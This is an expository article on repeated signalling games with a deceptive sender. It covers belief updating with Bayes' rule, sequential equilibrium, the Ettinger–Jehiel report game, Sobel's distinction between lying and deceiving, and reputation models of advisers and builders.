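# Repeated signalling games with a deceptive sender: updating beliefs, finding the equilibrium and proving it

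## What a repeated signalling game with a deceptive sender is

A signalling game has two players, a sender and a receiver, and the sender knows something that the receiver does not. The sender does something the receiver can see, such as making a statement, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In a repeated signalling game with a deceptive sender, the same two players meet over several stages, and the receiver does not know which kind of sender he faces. She may always report truthfully, or she may want him to be wrong, in which case she has to decide when a lie is worth the trust she will lose.

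*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) recounts an example from the Second World War. German forces gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. They kept the transmissions going and at first sent accurate and important information, probably to keep Moscow's trust high until a key moment, when a false report would do the most harm.

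### One stage

The simplest signalling game has one round. Chance draws the sender's type, her private characteristic, with probabilities both players know. The sender learns her type and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the type, then takes an action. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) traces the earliest work to Spence's model of education and Zahavi's of animal signals. In Spence's model, a worker knows her own ability, an employer sees only her schooling, and the wage depends on what the employer infers from it.

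Schooling is informative because it is costly. Other messages are free and affect the players' payoffs only through the receiver's response. Economists call games with such messages cheap talk. Some authors, including Wolitzky (2024) in *Lecture 3*, reserve the name "signalling game" for games with costly signals and treat cheap talk as a separate class, but Sobel's definition includes both.

A sender may randomise. Her mixed strategy gives, for each type $t$ and message $m$, the probability $\sigma(m\mid t)$ that type $t$ sends $m$. A strategic type chooses these probabilities to maximise her own payoff, while a committed type follows a fixed rule, such as always telling the truth. If the receiver knows the strategy and starts from the probabilities $\pi(t)$, Bayes' rule gives his belief about the type after message $m$:

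$$\mu(t\mid m)=\frac{\sigma(m\mid t)\,\pi(t)}{\sum_{t'}\sigma(m\mid t')\,\pi(t')}.$$

An example from Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, illustrates the formula. The sender's type is 0 or 1, and she can send message A or message B. Type 1 always sends B. Type 0 sends B with some probability $q$ and otherwise sends A. Suppose the two types are equally likely. After A the receiver is sure that he faces type 0. After B he gives type 1 the probability $\frac{1/2}{1/2+q/2}=\frac{1}{1+q}$. With $q=0$ the messages separate the types, and he always learns the type. With $q=1$ the types pool on B, and his belief stays at 1/2. With $q=1/2$ the messages partly separate the types. A reveals type 0, and B raises the probability of type 1 to 2/3.

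### Beliefs as part of the solution

The value of $q$ to expect depends on the payoffs and on what counts as a solution. The usual starting point is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. It is too weak here because it doesn't restrict what a player would do at points the equilibrium never reaches. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, gives an example in which player 1 can choose L, M or R, and player 2 has to move without knowing whether player 1 chose M or R. In both cases, player 2 does better with action B than with action A. Yet there is a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 chooses L because player 2 would respond to M or R with A, a threat player 2 would have no reason to carry out.

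The standard fix, subgame perfection, requires optimal play in every part of a game that could stand alone as a game. In a signalling game, the only such part is the whole game, because the receiver's decision cannot be separated from the sender's type, which he has not seen. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs part of the solution. They define an assessment as a strategy for every player together with a belief at every decision point, where a decision point groups all the situations that the player on the move cannot tell apart.

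Such an assessment is sequentially rational if, from every decision point on, each player's strategy is optimal given that player's belief there. It is a sequential equilibrium if it is also consistent, which means roughly that the beliefs fit the strategies, even at points the strategies never reach. Every finite game has at least one sequential equilibrium. Many authors instead use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a family of related concepts with simpler restrictions on beliefs. Manea prefers sequential equilibrium because different authors attach different conditions to the name "perfect Bayesian equilibrium".

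The pooling case above shows why unreached points matter. When $q=1$ nobody sends A, so Bayes' rule does not determine the receiver's belief after A (the formula becomes zero divided by zero). Yet type 0 pools only if she expects to do no better by sending A, and that depends on what the receiver would believe if he heard it.

### The same sender, stage after stage

In the repeated game, the same two players meet in a series of stages. Chance draws the sender's type once, at the start, and it never changes. The message in each stage concerns a new state of the world, which the sender knows and the receiver does not. After each stage the receiver revises his belief about the sender's type and carries it into the next stage. Each message therefore affects what the receiver does now and, through his belief about the type, how he takes every later message. A strategic sender has to weigh these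 two effects against each other, which she never has to do in a single round.

Game theorists first modelled reputation using threats. Two papers in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* addressed a puzzle of Reinhard Selten's: a chain store that faces a known, finite series of would-be competitors has no reason to fight any of them if everybody knows its payoffs. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) gave the competitors a small doubt about whether the store was a "strong" one that gains from a fight. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) let the competitors suspect that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. Either doubt is enough to make early fights worthwhile. Milgrom and Roberts also defined a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and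 use to predict what it will do, a definition that also applies to senders of messages.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied the idea to communication. One agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that reputation. A chain store that profits from looking strong would be glad to look strong forever, but, as Ettinger and Jehiel point out, a sender who wants the receiver to err gains only from passing as honest for a while.

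### The rules of the report game

Ettinger and Jehiel built their experiment on a game of this kind, the report game. Chance first draws the sender's type. With probability $\alpha$ she is benevolent, a committed type who reports the truth in every period, and otherwise she is malevolent, a strategic type. The experiment used $\alpha=1/5$ and $\alpha=1/10$. The sender and receiver then play twenty periods, and each period $k$ runs as follows.

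1. Chance draws the state $s_k$, which is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever happened before.
2. The sender sees $s_k$ and sends a message $m_k$, either 0 or 1. The message is true if $m_k=s_k$ and false otherwise.
3. The receiver sees the message and chooses an action $a_k$, any number from 0 to 1.
4. The receiver learns $s_k$, and with it whether the message was true.

The receiver wants his action $a_k$ to match the state $s_k$. His payoff in period $k$ is $\delta_k\left(1-(a_k-s_k)^2\right)$, and a malevolent sender's is $\delta_k(a_k-s_k)^2$, where $\delta_k$ is the period's weight. The two payoffs always add up to $\delta_k$, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Every period has weight 1 except the fifth, the key period, which has weight 5 or 10. Each player's total payoff is the sum over the twenty periods. Ettinger and Jehiel studied a key weight of 5 with $\alpha=1/5$,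 a key weight of 10 with $\alpha=1/5$, and a key weight of 5 with $\alpha=1/10$.

The payoffs use squares so that the action of a receiver who looks only at the current period shows how much he doubts the message. Suppose he thinks that the current message is false with probability $\lambda$, and write $d$ for the distance between his action and the message. His expected loss, per unit of weight, is $(1-\lambda)d^2+\lambda(1-d)^2$, which is smallest at $d=\lambda$. He therefore chooses an action at distance $\lambda$ from the message.

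If a receiver hears "1", thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is false, and chooses 0.9, his payoff depends on whether the message is true. If it is true, he earns 0.99 and a malevolent sender earns 0.01. If it is false, he earns 0.19 and she earns 0.81. In a key period of weight 5, that lie earns her 4.05, more than she could earn in any four ordinary periods combined. A receiver who ignores the messages and always chooses 1/2 cannot be hurt by a lie, because he earns three quarters of the weight in every period whatever the sender does. When the key weight is 5, he earns 18 out of a possible 24 over the whole game.

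Since the benevolent sender never lies and the truth comes out after every period, a single false message proves that the sender is malevolent, so she can exploit a good reputation only once. She could tell the truth in periods 1 to 4 and lie in period 5, which Ettinger and Jehiel call the deceptive tactic. But she would then be helping a receiver whom she wants to see fail for the first four periods, and a receiver who expected the tactic would be on his guard in period 5. In the sequential equilibrium, she randomises over when to tell her first lie.

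### Lying and deceiving

The name "deceptive tactic" covers four true messages and one false one, so lying and deceiving should be separate notions. Sobel distinguishes them. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is one of these", and he counts such a message as a lie if the true state is not among those it names, whatever the sender's aims or the receiver's reaction. Many philosophers would also require an intention to deceive. Sobel does not, and he finds some support in an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge whether the speakers in eight short stories had lied. Their judgements depended most on whether the speaker believed the statement to be false.

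Deception, by contrast, depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Suppose the truth is $\theta$. The message $m$ is deceptive if the sender had another message $n$ available, one that would have left the receiver giving $\theta$ some positive probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m)=p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n)+(1-p)\,\rho$$

for some $p$ with $0\le p<1$ and some belief $\rho$ that gives $\theta$ no probability at all. In words, the belief after $m$ is the belief after $n$ diluted with something entirely wrong. In the two-message example with $q=1/2$, suppose the type is 0 and the sender sends B. The receiver gives type 0 a probability of 1/3, where A would have made him certain of it. His belief after B is one third of the accurate belief and two thirds of the belief that the type is 1, so B is deceptive. If B means "I am type 1", it is a lie as well.

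Lying and deception can each occur without the other. Sellers who praise their goods in terms that every buyer discounts lie without deceiving anyone. Someone who uses true statements to create a false impression deceives without lying. A receiver whose belief does not change with the message cannot be deceived, however often the sender lies.

Whether a message counts as deceptive depends on what the receiver's resulting belief is compared with. Sobel compares it with the beliefs that other messages would have induced. He rejects the receiver's starting belief as the benchmark, partly because a sender could then count as deceptive when her messages change nothing. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in a model of costly lying that Sobel discusses, call a belief false only if it is inconsistent with the starting probabilities and the equilibrium strategies, so on their definition nobody is ever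 deceived in an ordinary equilibrium. The two sides agree on the outcomes of the games and disagree only about whether to use the word "deceived" for a receiver who reasons correctly and still ends up misled.

### Right on average and still deceived

Sobel's usage makes sense once we separate the average over all plays from a single play. Suppose the receiver who chooses 0.9 after hearing "1" is right that such messages are false one time in ten. He earns 0.99 when the message is true and 0.19 when it is false, which averages 0.91. Ignoring the message would have earned him 0.75. He has no better estimate of the odds, so 0.9 is his best choice. When the message is false, though, he believes something far from the truth because of what the sender told him. In Sobel's words, a rational receiver "is not deceived 'on average'". He knows that he will sometimes be misled, and he accepts this because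 he would earn less by ignoring the messages.

The same thing happens to his belief about the type, even when the sender tells the truth. Let $\alpha=1/5$ and suppose that a malevolent sender lies in period 1 half of the time. The message is false with probability 2/5, and the receiver then knows that she is malevolent. It is true with probability 3/5, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability that she is benevolent from 1/5 to 1/3. His reasoning is sound, since the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 1/5. But half of malevolent senders tell the truth, and when he faces one of them, his belief moves the wrong way. By Sobel's test, applied to the type, the true message is deceptive in this case, because a lie would have revealed that she is malevolent.

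Sobel describes his 1985 model as one in which a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's deceives him by telling the truth, and each honest statement makes the receiver easier to exploit later. The receiver feels no harm at the time. In the period 1 just described, he thinks the message is false with probability 2/5 and chooses accordingly, so he earns 0.84 from the truth and would have earned 0.64 from a lie.

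## Setting up the game: types, observation, stakes and horizon

The report game assumes that the benevolent sender cannot lie, that the malevolent sender faces no penalty for lying, that the fifth period counts for more than the others, and that one receiver stays for exactly twenty periods. Other papers make different assumptions on each point, and these considerably change what a deceptive sender can gain.

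### The honest type

The honest type can be a committed type, as in the report game, or a player who wants what the receiver wants and chooses her messages strategically. Whether this distinction matters depends on what the dishonest type wants.

In Sobel's 1985 model, as in the report game, the deceptive sender wants the receiver to misjudge a state that is 0 or 1. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, call such a sender an enemy who behaves like a friend until she exploits her reputation. Sobel assumed that the friend tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, points out that this assumption is harmless in this setting. If friends always tell the truth, a true message never counts against the sender, so a friend who was free to lie would have no reason to. The same is true of the benevolent sender in the report game.

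Morris then replaced the enemy with an adviser biased in one known direction, which removes the harmlessness. In one of his interpretations, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset. The state is 1 if the asset will do well and 0 if it won't, with equal probability. The adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability $\gamma$, between 1/2 and 1. With probability $\alpha$ she is good and shares the investor's aim of setting the investment level as close as possible to the state. Otherwise she has surplus stock to sell and wants him to invest as much as possible, whatever the state. She announces 0 or 1, he chooses a level, and the state is revealed. He then revises his belief about her, and they play once more with a new state.

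Reputation no longer matters in the second period, so the good adviser reports her signal and the bad one announces 1. The investor responds more strongly to a 1 the more he trusts the adviser, so both types want to enter the second period with a good reputation.

Now suppose that the good adviser also reports her signal truthfully in the first period. The bad adviser cannot be doing the same, because a 1 would then cost her no reputation and she would always send it. She must announce 1 more often than the good adviser does: always after signal 1, and with some probability $\nu>0$ after signal 0. If the adviser announces 1 and the state turns out to be 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is good as

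$$\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\alpha\gamma+(1-\alpha)\left[\gamma+(1-\gamma)\nu\right]},$$

which is less than $\alpha$. She recommended the asset, she was right, and her reputation has still fallen.

Let $\gamma=3/4$ and $\alpha=1/2$, and suppose the bad adviser cares equally about the two decisions, so she always announces 1. The investor's belief that the adviser is good then falls from 1/2 to 3/7 if an announcement of 1 proves right, and to 1/5 if it proves wrong. After an announcement of 0, the belief rises to 1.

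A good adviser who has seen signal 1 must therefore choose between helping the investor now and keeping her influence over his next decision. If she tells the truth, he invests 7/12, and if she announces 0, he invests only 1/4. Telling the truth reduces her squared loss by 0.222 on the current decision and raises it by 0.019 on the next one. She tells the truth unless the second decision matters to her more than about twelve times as much as the first.

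Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the adviser conveys no information in the first period. As the good adviser announces 0 more often, announcing 1 hurts her reputation more, and the investor learns less from a 0, so a false 0 does less harm. Both effects tempt her to announce 0 even more often. Eventually the bad adviser stops announcing 1 too, because the investor wouldn't believe it. Morris's title refers to speakers who avoid true statements because of what listeners would infer about them. Morris's result requires the adviser's signal to be fallible. With a perfect signal, both types could tell the truth in the first period if they cared enough about the second, because the investor could treat any mismatch between the announcement and the true state as proof of a bad adviser.

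### What a lie costs

In all of these games, lying has no cost except its effect on later trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies a single-round game in which the marginal cost of lying rises with the size of the lie, which turns cheap talk into costly signalling. Low types reveal themselves, and high types pool.

In a repeated game the receiver may not know how much the sender loses by lying. In the most extreme case there are two types, one who never breaks her word and one who loses nothing by breaking it. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies this case with promises in place of reports. Each period a firm privately learns whether high quality is cheap or expensive to produce, announces high or low quality, and then delivers one or the other to a new customer, who decides whether to trust the announcement. Later customers see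 only whether the firm kept its past promises. The honest firm chooses its announcements freely but always keeps them. If quality is cheap half the time, a firm whose customers always believed it would get an average payoff of 0.5 by promising high quality only in the cheap periods.

The firm may get nothing, because there is an equilibrium in which both types always announce and deliver low quality and no customer ever trusts the firm. A customer who heard a promise of high quality would conclude that the firm was opportunistic, so the honest firm never makes one. This equilibrium breaks down if, in each period, there is a small chance that only one of the two qualities is possible. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so customers can no longer take the promise as proof that the firm is opportunistic. If each quality is the only possible one 1 per cent of the time, a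 patient firm of either type gets at least 0.46 in every equilibrium. Whenever a customer doubts the promise and the firm keeps it, the firm's reputation for honesty rises by a definite amount, so this can happen only a limited number of times. The opportunistic firm benefits as well because it can always copy the honest one.

A different example, from Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (2016), covers costs between these extremes. A builder proposes one project per stage, each to a new mayor. One project in three is good for the city, and she knows which ones are. A mayor gets 1 from approving a good project, −1 from approving a bad one and 0 from rejecting either, so he approves only if he thinks the project is at least as likely to be good as bad. The builder gets 1 from every approval. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, analyses games of this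 form in which the sender also loses $c$ whenever her recommendation is false. Suppose $c$ is below 1, so that the builder would lie about a bad project if mayors believed her.

If the mayors know $c$, the builder can never average more than 1/3, however patient she is, and she gets 1/3 by recommending only the good projects. If they don't know it, every type except the one with the highest cost can do better. A builder who finds lying easy can gain a reputation as one who finds it hard, and mayors trust such builders more. As the highest possible cost approaches 1, the best equilibrium payoff of a very patient builder with cost $c$ approaches $\tfrac13+\tfrac13(1-c)$, which is 2/3 for a builder with no scruples ($c=0$) and 1/2 for one with $c=1/2$.

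Pei's figures describe the best equilibrium for the sender, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues give a lower bound on her payoff that holds in every equilibrium. Pei himself regards his main result as a proof of concept. He also finds that more honesty in the population can hurt the liars. Suppose that some types would rather tell the truth than win an approval by lying, and that one of them would never lie. The others in this scrupulous group can always secure the payoff of full honesty by copying her, so they won't lie occasionally if that gives them a lower payoff, and the unscrupulous types lose the cover they need. The problem disappears if the sender can state at the outset which group she belongs to, in a message that doesn't itself affect payoffs.

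### Stakes

An enemy who intends to cash in has to decide when, and that depends heavily on how much each stage is worth. The report game's payoffs show this with a little algebra. Suppose that the receiver keeps his action at a fixed distance $\lambda<1/2$ from the message until he catches a lie, after which he ignores the sender and chooses 1/2. This gives her a quarter of the weight in every later period. If she lies in period $k$, her payoff from periods $k$ and $k+1$ is $(1-\lambda)^2\delta_k+\tfrac14\delta_{k+1}$. If she tells the truth in period $k$ and lies in the next, it is $\lambda^2\delta_k+(1-\lambda)^2\delta_{k+1}$. Later periods are worth the same to her either way, so she prefers to wait when

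$$\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k}>\frac{4}{3-2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, she waits only if the next period is worth at least 1.43 times as much as this one. With equal stakes she never waits, however trusting the receiver is. Equal stakes can keep her honest for a while only if the receiver becomes less doubtful as true messages accumulate, and this calculation rules that out by holding $\lambda$ fixed.

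A single large stage can make it better for the sender to delay her lie. Still with $\lambda=0.1$, and counting payoffs over the first five periods, she can either lie in period 1 or send four true messages and lie in period 5. If the fifth period has weight 5, the early lie earns her 2.81 and the late one 4.09. If it has weight 1, the early lie earns 1.81 and the late one 0.85.

Morris's bad adviser responds to stakes in the same way. She always recommends the asset when the two decisions matter equally to her, but when the second matters ten times as much, she sometimes reports a bad signal truthfully. She does this most readily when the investor is unsure about her. If he is nearly certain either way, one report will hardly change his mind, so she mostly lies. Sobel drew the more hopeful conclusion from models of this kind that long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts,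 since reliable behaviour is worthwhile as long as there is enough left to gain from it.

### One receiver or many, a last stage or none

If a new receiver arrives at each stage and cannot see the past, the sender has no reputation to protect and the repeated game splits into separate single rounds. Morris asks whether the investor in his model would be better off that way. The investor would lose the restraint that reputation puts on the bad adviser and the chance to learn which type he faces. But the good adviser would have no reason to distort her advice to protect her reputation, and this gain can outweigh the losses when the second decision matters a great deal.

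Receivers who do see the record can hold a sender to account as well as a single receiver can, so long as the record is clear. When the sender's own information is unreliable, Benabou and Laroque (1992) found in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* that opportunists can mislead a market repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. Short-lived receivers such as the mayors approve a project only if today's odds justify it, while a receiver who deals with the builder for years might approve a doubtful project now to keep her truthful later.

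The horizon matters most when the receiver has no doubt about the sender's type. If everybody knows that the builder is unscrupulous and that there will be a last project, she will lie about it, the last mayor will ignore her, and so she has nothing to protect at the stage before. The argument runs back to the beginning. A small doubt about her type can stop it, as in the chain-store game, and so can the absence of a last stage. Let $\beta$ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 due one stage later. Best and Quigley suppose that mayors follow the builder's recommendations until she recommends a bad project and ignore her for ever afterwards. The lie gains her 1 today and costs her an average of 1/3 in every later stage, so she stays truthful if

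$$\frac{\beta}{3(1-\beta)}>1,$$

that is, if $\beta$ exceeds 3/4.

The threat works on the builder because she gains when mayors trust her, but it would not work on the malevolent sender of the report game. That sender earns nothing by telling the truth to a receiver who fully believes her, and a quarter of the weight when he ignores her, so being ignored is better for her. An infinite horizon therefore cannot make her honest, and she can build a reputation only if the receiver has some doubt about her type.

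Even where the threat of permanent silence works, the players may not want to carry it out. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an infinitely repeated game between one adviser and one decision-maker, with a new state each round, some conflict of interest and no hidden types. They keep only equilibria in which the players never both prefer to switch to another phase of the same equilibrium. Permanent silence fails this test because both would prefer to go back to the beginning.

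Without the test, a patient pair can reach the decision-maker's best outcome, in which the adviser tells the full truth and he uses it entirely to his advantage. With the test, no equilibrium comes close to that outcome, so the two have to compromise. One compromise is for the adviser to tell the truth and the decision-maker to sometimes do what she would like. Another is for her to exaggerate regularly and for him to act as if he believed her, though he knows she is exaggerating.

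### Binding oneself to a rule

So far the sender decides what to say after she has seen the state. Suppose instead that the builder could commit in advance to a reporting rule that the mayors know. Her best rule is to recommend every good project and half of the bad ones. A recommended project is then equally likely to be good or bad, the mayor approves it, and two thirds of her projects are approved overall. The mayors do no better than if they rejected everything, whereas full honesty would have given them an expected payoff of 1/3 per stage.

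Best and Quigley show that the builder's record, however long, can't replace a binding promise, even when mayors learn the truth about every past project. To beat 1/3, she has to recommend some bad projects and reject others, at random. She will do this only if both recommendations leave her equally well off, so the loss of trust after a lie has to cancel the gain from it. If the random choice always came out as an honest rejection, she would never get a bad project through and would average at most 1/3. Since she is indifferent every time, her strategy as a whole can earn no more than that. In such equilibria, mayors repeatedly catch a lie and then ignore her for a while, which leaves both sides worse off.

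Their remedy is for the builder to toss a coin under a cup before each recommendation, so that only she can see it, and to lift the cup after the mayor has decided. Her rule is to recommend a bad project if the coin shows heads and reject it if it shows tails. The mayor is as unsure of her recommendation as before. Afterwards anyone can check that she followed the coin, so nobody needs to punish her for a permitted lie, and she earns 2/3. If breaking the rule would lose her all future trust, she keeps to it whenever $\beta$ exceeds 3/5, which is less patience than plain honesty requires. In Pei's game a very patient builder can get close to the same payoff without a coin, if the mayors think it possible that lying lowers her payoff by nearly as much as an approval raises it.

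### What to write down first

A belief depends directly on the starting probabilities, on how each type reports, and on what the receiver gets to see. Payoffs, stakes and horizon come in because they determine how a strategic type will report. Before any belief can be computed, the following have to be on paper:

1. The sender's types and their starting probabilities, with a fixed rule for each committed type and payoffs for each strategic one.
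2. The possible states, their probabilities, whether chance draws a new one at each stage, and how accurately the sender observes it.
3. The messages open to each type, what each message literally means, and what a false one costs.
4. The receiver's actions and payoffs, and whether the same receiver comes back.
5. What the receiver learns after each stage, and how much of the earlier record he can see.
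6. The weight of each stage, and either the number of stages or the discount factor.
7. Any device that binds a player to a rule, and who can check it.
8. A trial strategy: for each type, the probability of each message at every point where she has to choose one.

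## Updating the receiver's belief after each message

Given a trial strategy, Bayes' theorem gives the receiver's belief after any record of play, one stage at a time. In the report game, if the receiver has not caught a lie, his belief at the start of period $k$ is a single number $b_k$, the probability that the sender is malevolent. It starts at $b_1=1-\alpha$, which is 0.8 when one sender in five is benevolent.

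### From one stage to the next

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a malevolent sender lies in period $k$ if she has told the truth until then, and suppose that she lies equally often in both states. Both types then send 0 and 1 with equal probability, so the message alone doesn't help the receiver tell them apart. He learns about her type only when he observes the state and can check whether the message was true.

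A message can be true because the sender is benevolent, which has probability $1-b_k$, or because she is malevolent and has chosen the truth this time, which has probability $b_k(1-p_k)$. It is false only if a malevolent sender lies, which has probability $\lambda_k=b_kp_k$. After a true message, the new belief is the malevolent sender's share of the true messages:

$$b_{k+1}=\frac{b_k(1-p_k)}{(1-b_k)+b_k(1-p_k)}=\frac{b_k(1-p_k)}{1-b_kp_k}.$$

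After a false message her share is $b_kp_k/(b_kp_k)=1$.

The same reasoning works with any number of types and messages. If $h$ is the record of play so far, the belief after a further message $m$ is

$$\mu(t\mid h,m)=\frac{\sigma(m\mid t,h)\,\mu(t\mid h)}{\sum_{t'}\sigma(m\mid t',h)\,\mu(t'\mid h)}.$$

This is the formula for a single round, with the current belief in place of the starting probabilities. The message probabilities now depend on the record, because a strategic sender may behave differently after different histories.

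The receiver can also do the whole calculation at once. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, study games in which one player knows a fixed fact that the other must infer. For each possible fact, they multiply its starting probability by the probabilities of all the informed player's actions so far, then divide by the sum of these products. Ettinger and Jehiel use this form in the working paper on the report game, where the chance of a false message in period $k$, after a record without lies, is

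$$\lambda_k=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,(1-p_1)\cdots(1-p_{k-1})\,p_k}{(1-\alpha)\,(1-p_1)\cdots(1-p_{k-1})+\alpha}.$$

Both routes give the same answer because each stage enters the calculation exactly once.

### The same rule as odds

The arithmetic is easier with odds. Write the formula for two types $t$ and $t'$ and divide one by the other. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\mu(t\mid h,m)}{\mu(t'\mid h,m)}=\frac{\mu(t\mid h)}{\mu(t'\mid h)}\times\frac{\sigma(m\mid t,h)}{\sigma(m\mid t',h)}.$$

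After each message, the receiver multiplies the odds that the sender is malevolent by the probability that a malevolent sender would send that message, divided by the probability that a benevolent sender would. A message that both types are equally likely to send leaves the odds unchanged. In the report game, a true message multiplies the odds by $1-p_k$, since a benevolent sender always tells the truth. A false message makes the odds infinite, and no later message can lower them.

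A lie does less damage to the builder's reputation if both types sometimes lie. Pei's *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), an early draft of the paper on private lying costs, contains such equilibria for the game between the builder and the mayors. While the mayors are still learning, every type of builder sometimes lies, and the type with the highest lying cost lies least. Suppose the highest-cost type recommends a bad project with probability 0.2 and a low-cost type does so with probability 0.6. Each lie then triples the odds that the builder has a low cost, and each honest rejection of a bad project halves them. After one lie and two honest rejections, the odds are three quarters of what they were, so a builder who has damaged her reputation can rebuild it.

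### The belief path in the report game

In the sequential equilibrium of the version with a key weight of 5 and $\alpha=1/5$, a malevolent sender who has not yet lied lies with probability $p_k$ in period $k$. This probability is about 0.482, 0.458, 0.387 and 0.203 in the first four periods and 1 in the fifth, which leaves her indifferent about when to tell her first lie. The receiver's odds that the sender is malevolent start at 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and each true message multiplies them by $1-p_k$.

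| Period | Odds that she is malevolent | Belief $b_k$ | Her lying probability $p_k$ | Chance of a false message $\lambda_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 0.800 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| 2 | 2.072 | 0.674 | 0.458 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 1.123 | 0.529 | 0.387 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.408 | 0.203 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.354 | 1 | 0.354 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column matches the distances between message and action that Ettinger and Jehiel calculate for the receiver, apart from a rounding difference of 0.001 in period 3.

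Suppose the game is played a thousand times. In 200 of these plays the sender is benevolent and never lies. Of the 800 malevolent senders, about 414 have not yet lied after one period, 225 after two, 138 after three and 110 after four. A receiver who has heard four true messages is therefore in one of about 310 plays, and in about 110 of those the sender is about to lie to him.

The first true message lowers the belief that the sender is malevolent by 0.126, and the fourth lowers it by only 0.054. By the fourth period, a malevolent sender who has not yet lied tells the truth four times in five, so a true message is only weak evidence that the sender is benevolent. The chance of a false message then jumps from 0.083 in period 4 to 0.354 in period 5, the key period, although the belief is at its lowest so far. This chance is the product of the belief and the malevolent sender's lying probability,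 which rises almost fivefold between the two periods.

If the fifth message is also true, the receiver's belief that the sender is malevolent falls to 0, because a malevolent sender following this strategy would have lied by then. If the first lie comes later, the rule does not determine the belief, because this never happens under the strategy.

### One record, several beliefs

To fill in the table, the receiver needed the lying probabilities as well as the messages. Castellon Koltun and colleagues point out that a player who does not know the informed player's strategy cannot compute the belief. The table below keeps the prior of 0.8 and the four true messages, and changes only the strategy that the receiver attributes to a malevolent sender.

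| Assumed strategy of a malevolent sender | Belief after four true messages | Chance of a lie in period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium probabilities | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Always the deceptive tactic (four truths, then a lie) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| A lie with probability 1/2 in every period | 0.200 | 0.100 |

If every malevolent sender used the deceptive tactic, both types would tell the truth for four periods. Each likelihood ratio would be 1, and the receiver would learn nothing from four accurate reports. If malevolent senders lied half the time, each true message would halve the odds that the sender is malevolent, so four would lower them from 4 to 1/4. The receiver therefore cannot work out how much four true reports should reassure him without specifying how a malevolent sender would behave.

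### The belief he expects to hold

Before period 1, the receiver can work out what he will believe afterwards. With probability 0.386 he will catch a lie and hold a belief of 1. With probability 0.614 he will hear the truth and hold a belief of 0.674. The average is

$$0.386\times1+0.614\times0.674=0.80,$$

which is the belief he already has. This holds for any strategy, any number of types and any stage. To average the belief in type $t$ over messages, multiply each possible new belief by the probability of the message that leads to it. That probability is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it cancels, leaving

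$$\sum_m \sigma(m\mid t,h)\,\mu(t\mid h)=\mu(t\mid h),$$

because the probabilities of all of type $t$'s messages add up to 1. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value a martingale.

The receiver's updated beliefs must average back to his starting belief, so if they don't, the calculation contains a mistake. For the same reason, if he knows a deceptive sender's strategy, she can make him trust her more in some plays only if he trusts her less in others. In the report game, she lowers his belief that she is malevolent to 0.674 by telling the truth, which reassures him because other malevolent senders lie in the same period.

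The receiver's average belief stays at 0.80 only when the average covers both types, weighted by his prior. If the sender is malevolent, she lies in period 1 with probability 0.482, and his average belief afterwards is $0.482\times1+0.518\times0.674=0.831$. If she is benevolent, his belief always falls to 0.674. His belief moves toward the truth on average in both cases, and weighting the two results by his prior gives $0.8\times0.831+0.2\times0.674=0.80$.

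Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, show that this drift is general. Let $\sigma_m$ be the true type's probability of sending message $m$ and $P_m$ the probability of $m$ over all types. Averaged over the messages that the true type sends, the belief in that type is its old value times

$$\sum_m\frac{\sigma_m^2}{P_m}=1+\sum_m\frac{(\sigma_m-P_m)^2}{P_m}\;\ge\;1.$$

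The two sides are equal only when the true type's messages have the same distribution as messages across all types, and so carry no information. Francetich and Kreps credit a closely related result to Alan Turing, by way of the statistician I. J. Good.

A receiver's belief in the truth can rise on average even when the most likely single update lowers it. In one example, Alice gives a probability of 0.1 to a die being loaded so that it shows five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, there is an 80 per cent chance that one throw will show something other than five and lower her belief to 0.096. A five would raise it to 0.118. Her average belief after one throw of the loaded die is 0.1006, slightly above her starting belief.

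Francetich and Kreps also bound the probability that the evidence misleads the receiver. If he initially gives the true type probability $\pi$, the probability that his belief in it is below $\varepsilon$ at any given date is at most $\ln\pi/\ln\varepsilon$. For a malevolent sender in the report game, with $\pi=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.36$, the bound is 0.22. The actual probability at the start of period 5 is 0.137, which is the probability that she tells no lies in the first four periods.

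All of these guarantees assume that the receiver is right about the sender's strategy. If he expects the equilibrium mixture but meets a malevolent sender who always uses the deceptive tactic, his belief that she is malevolent falls from 0.8 to 0.354 every time, and neither the drift nor the bound protects him.

### How often the truth can surprise him

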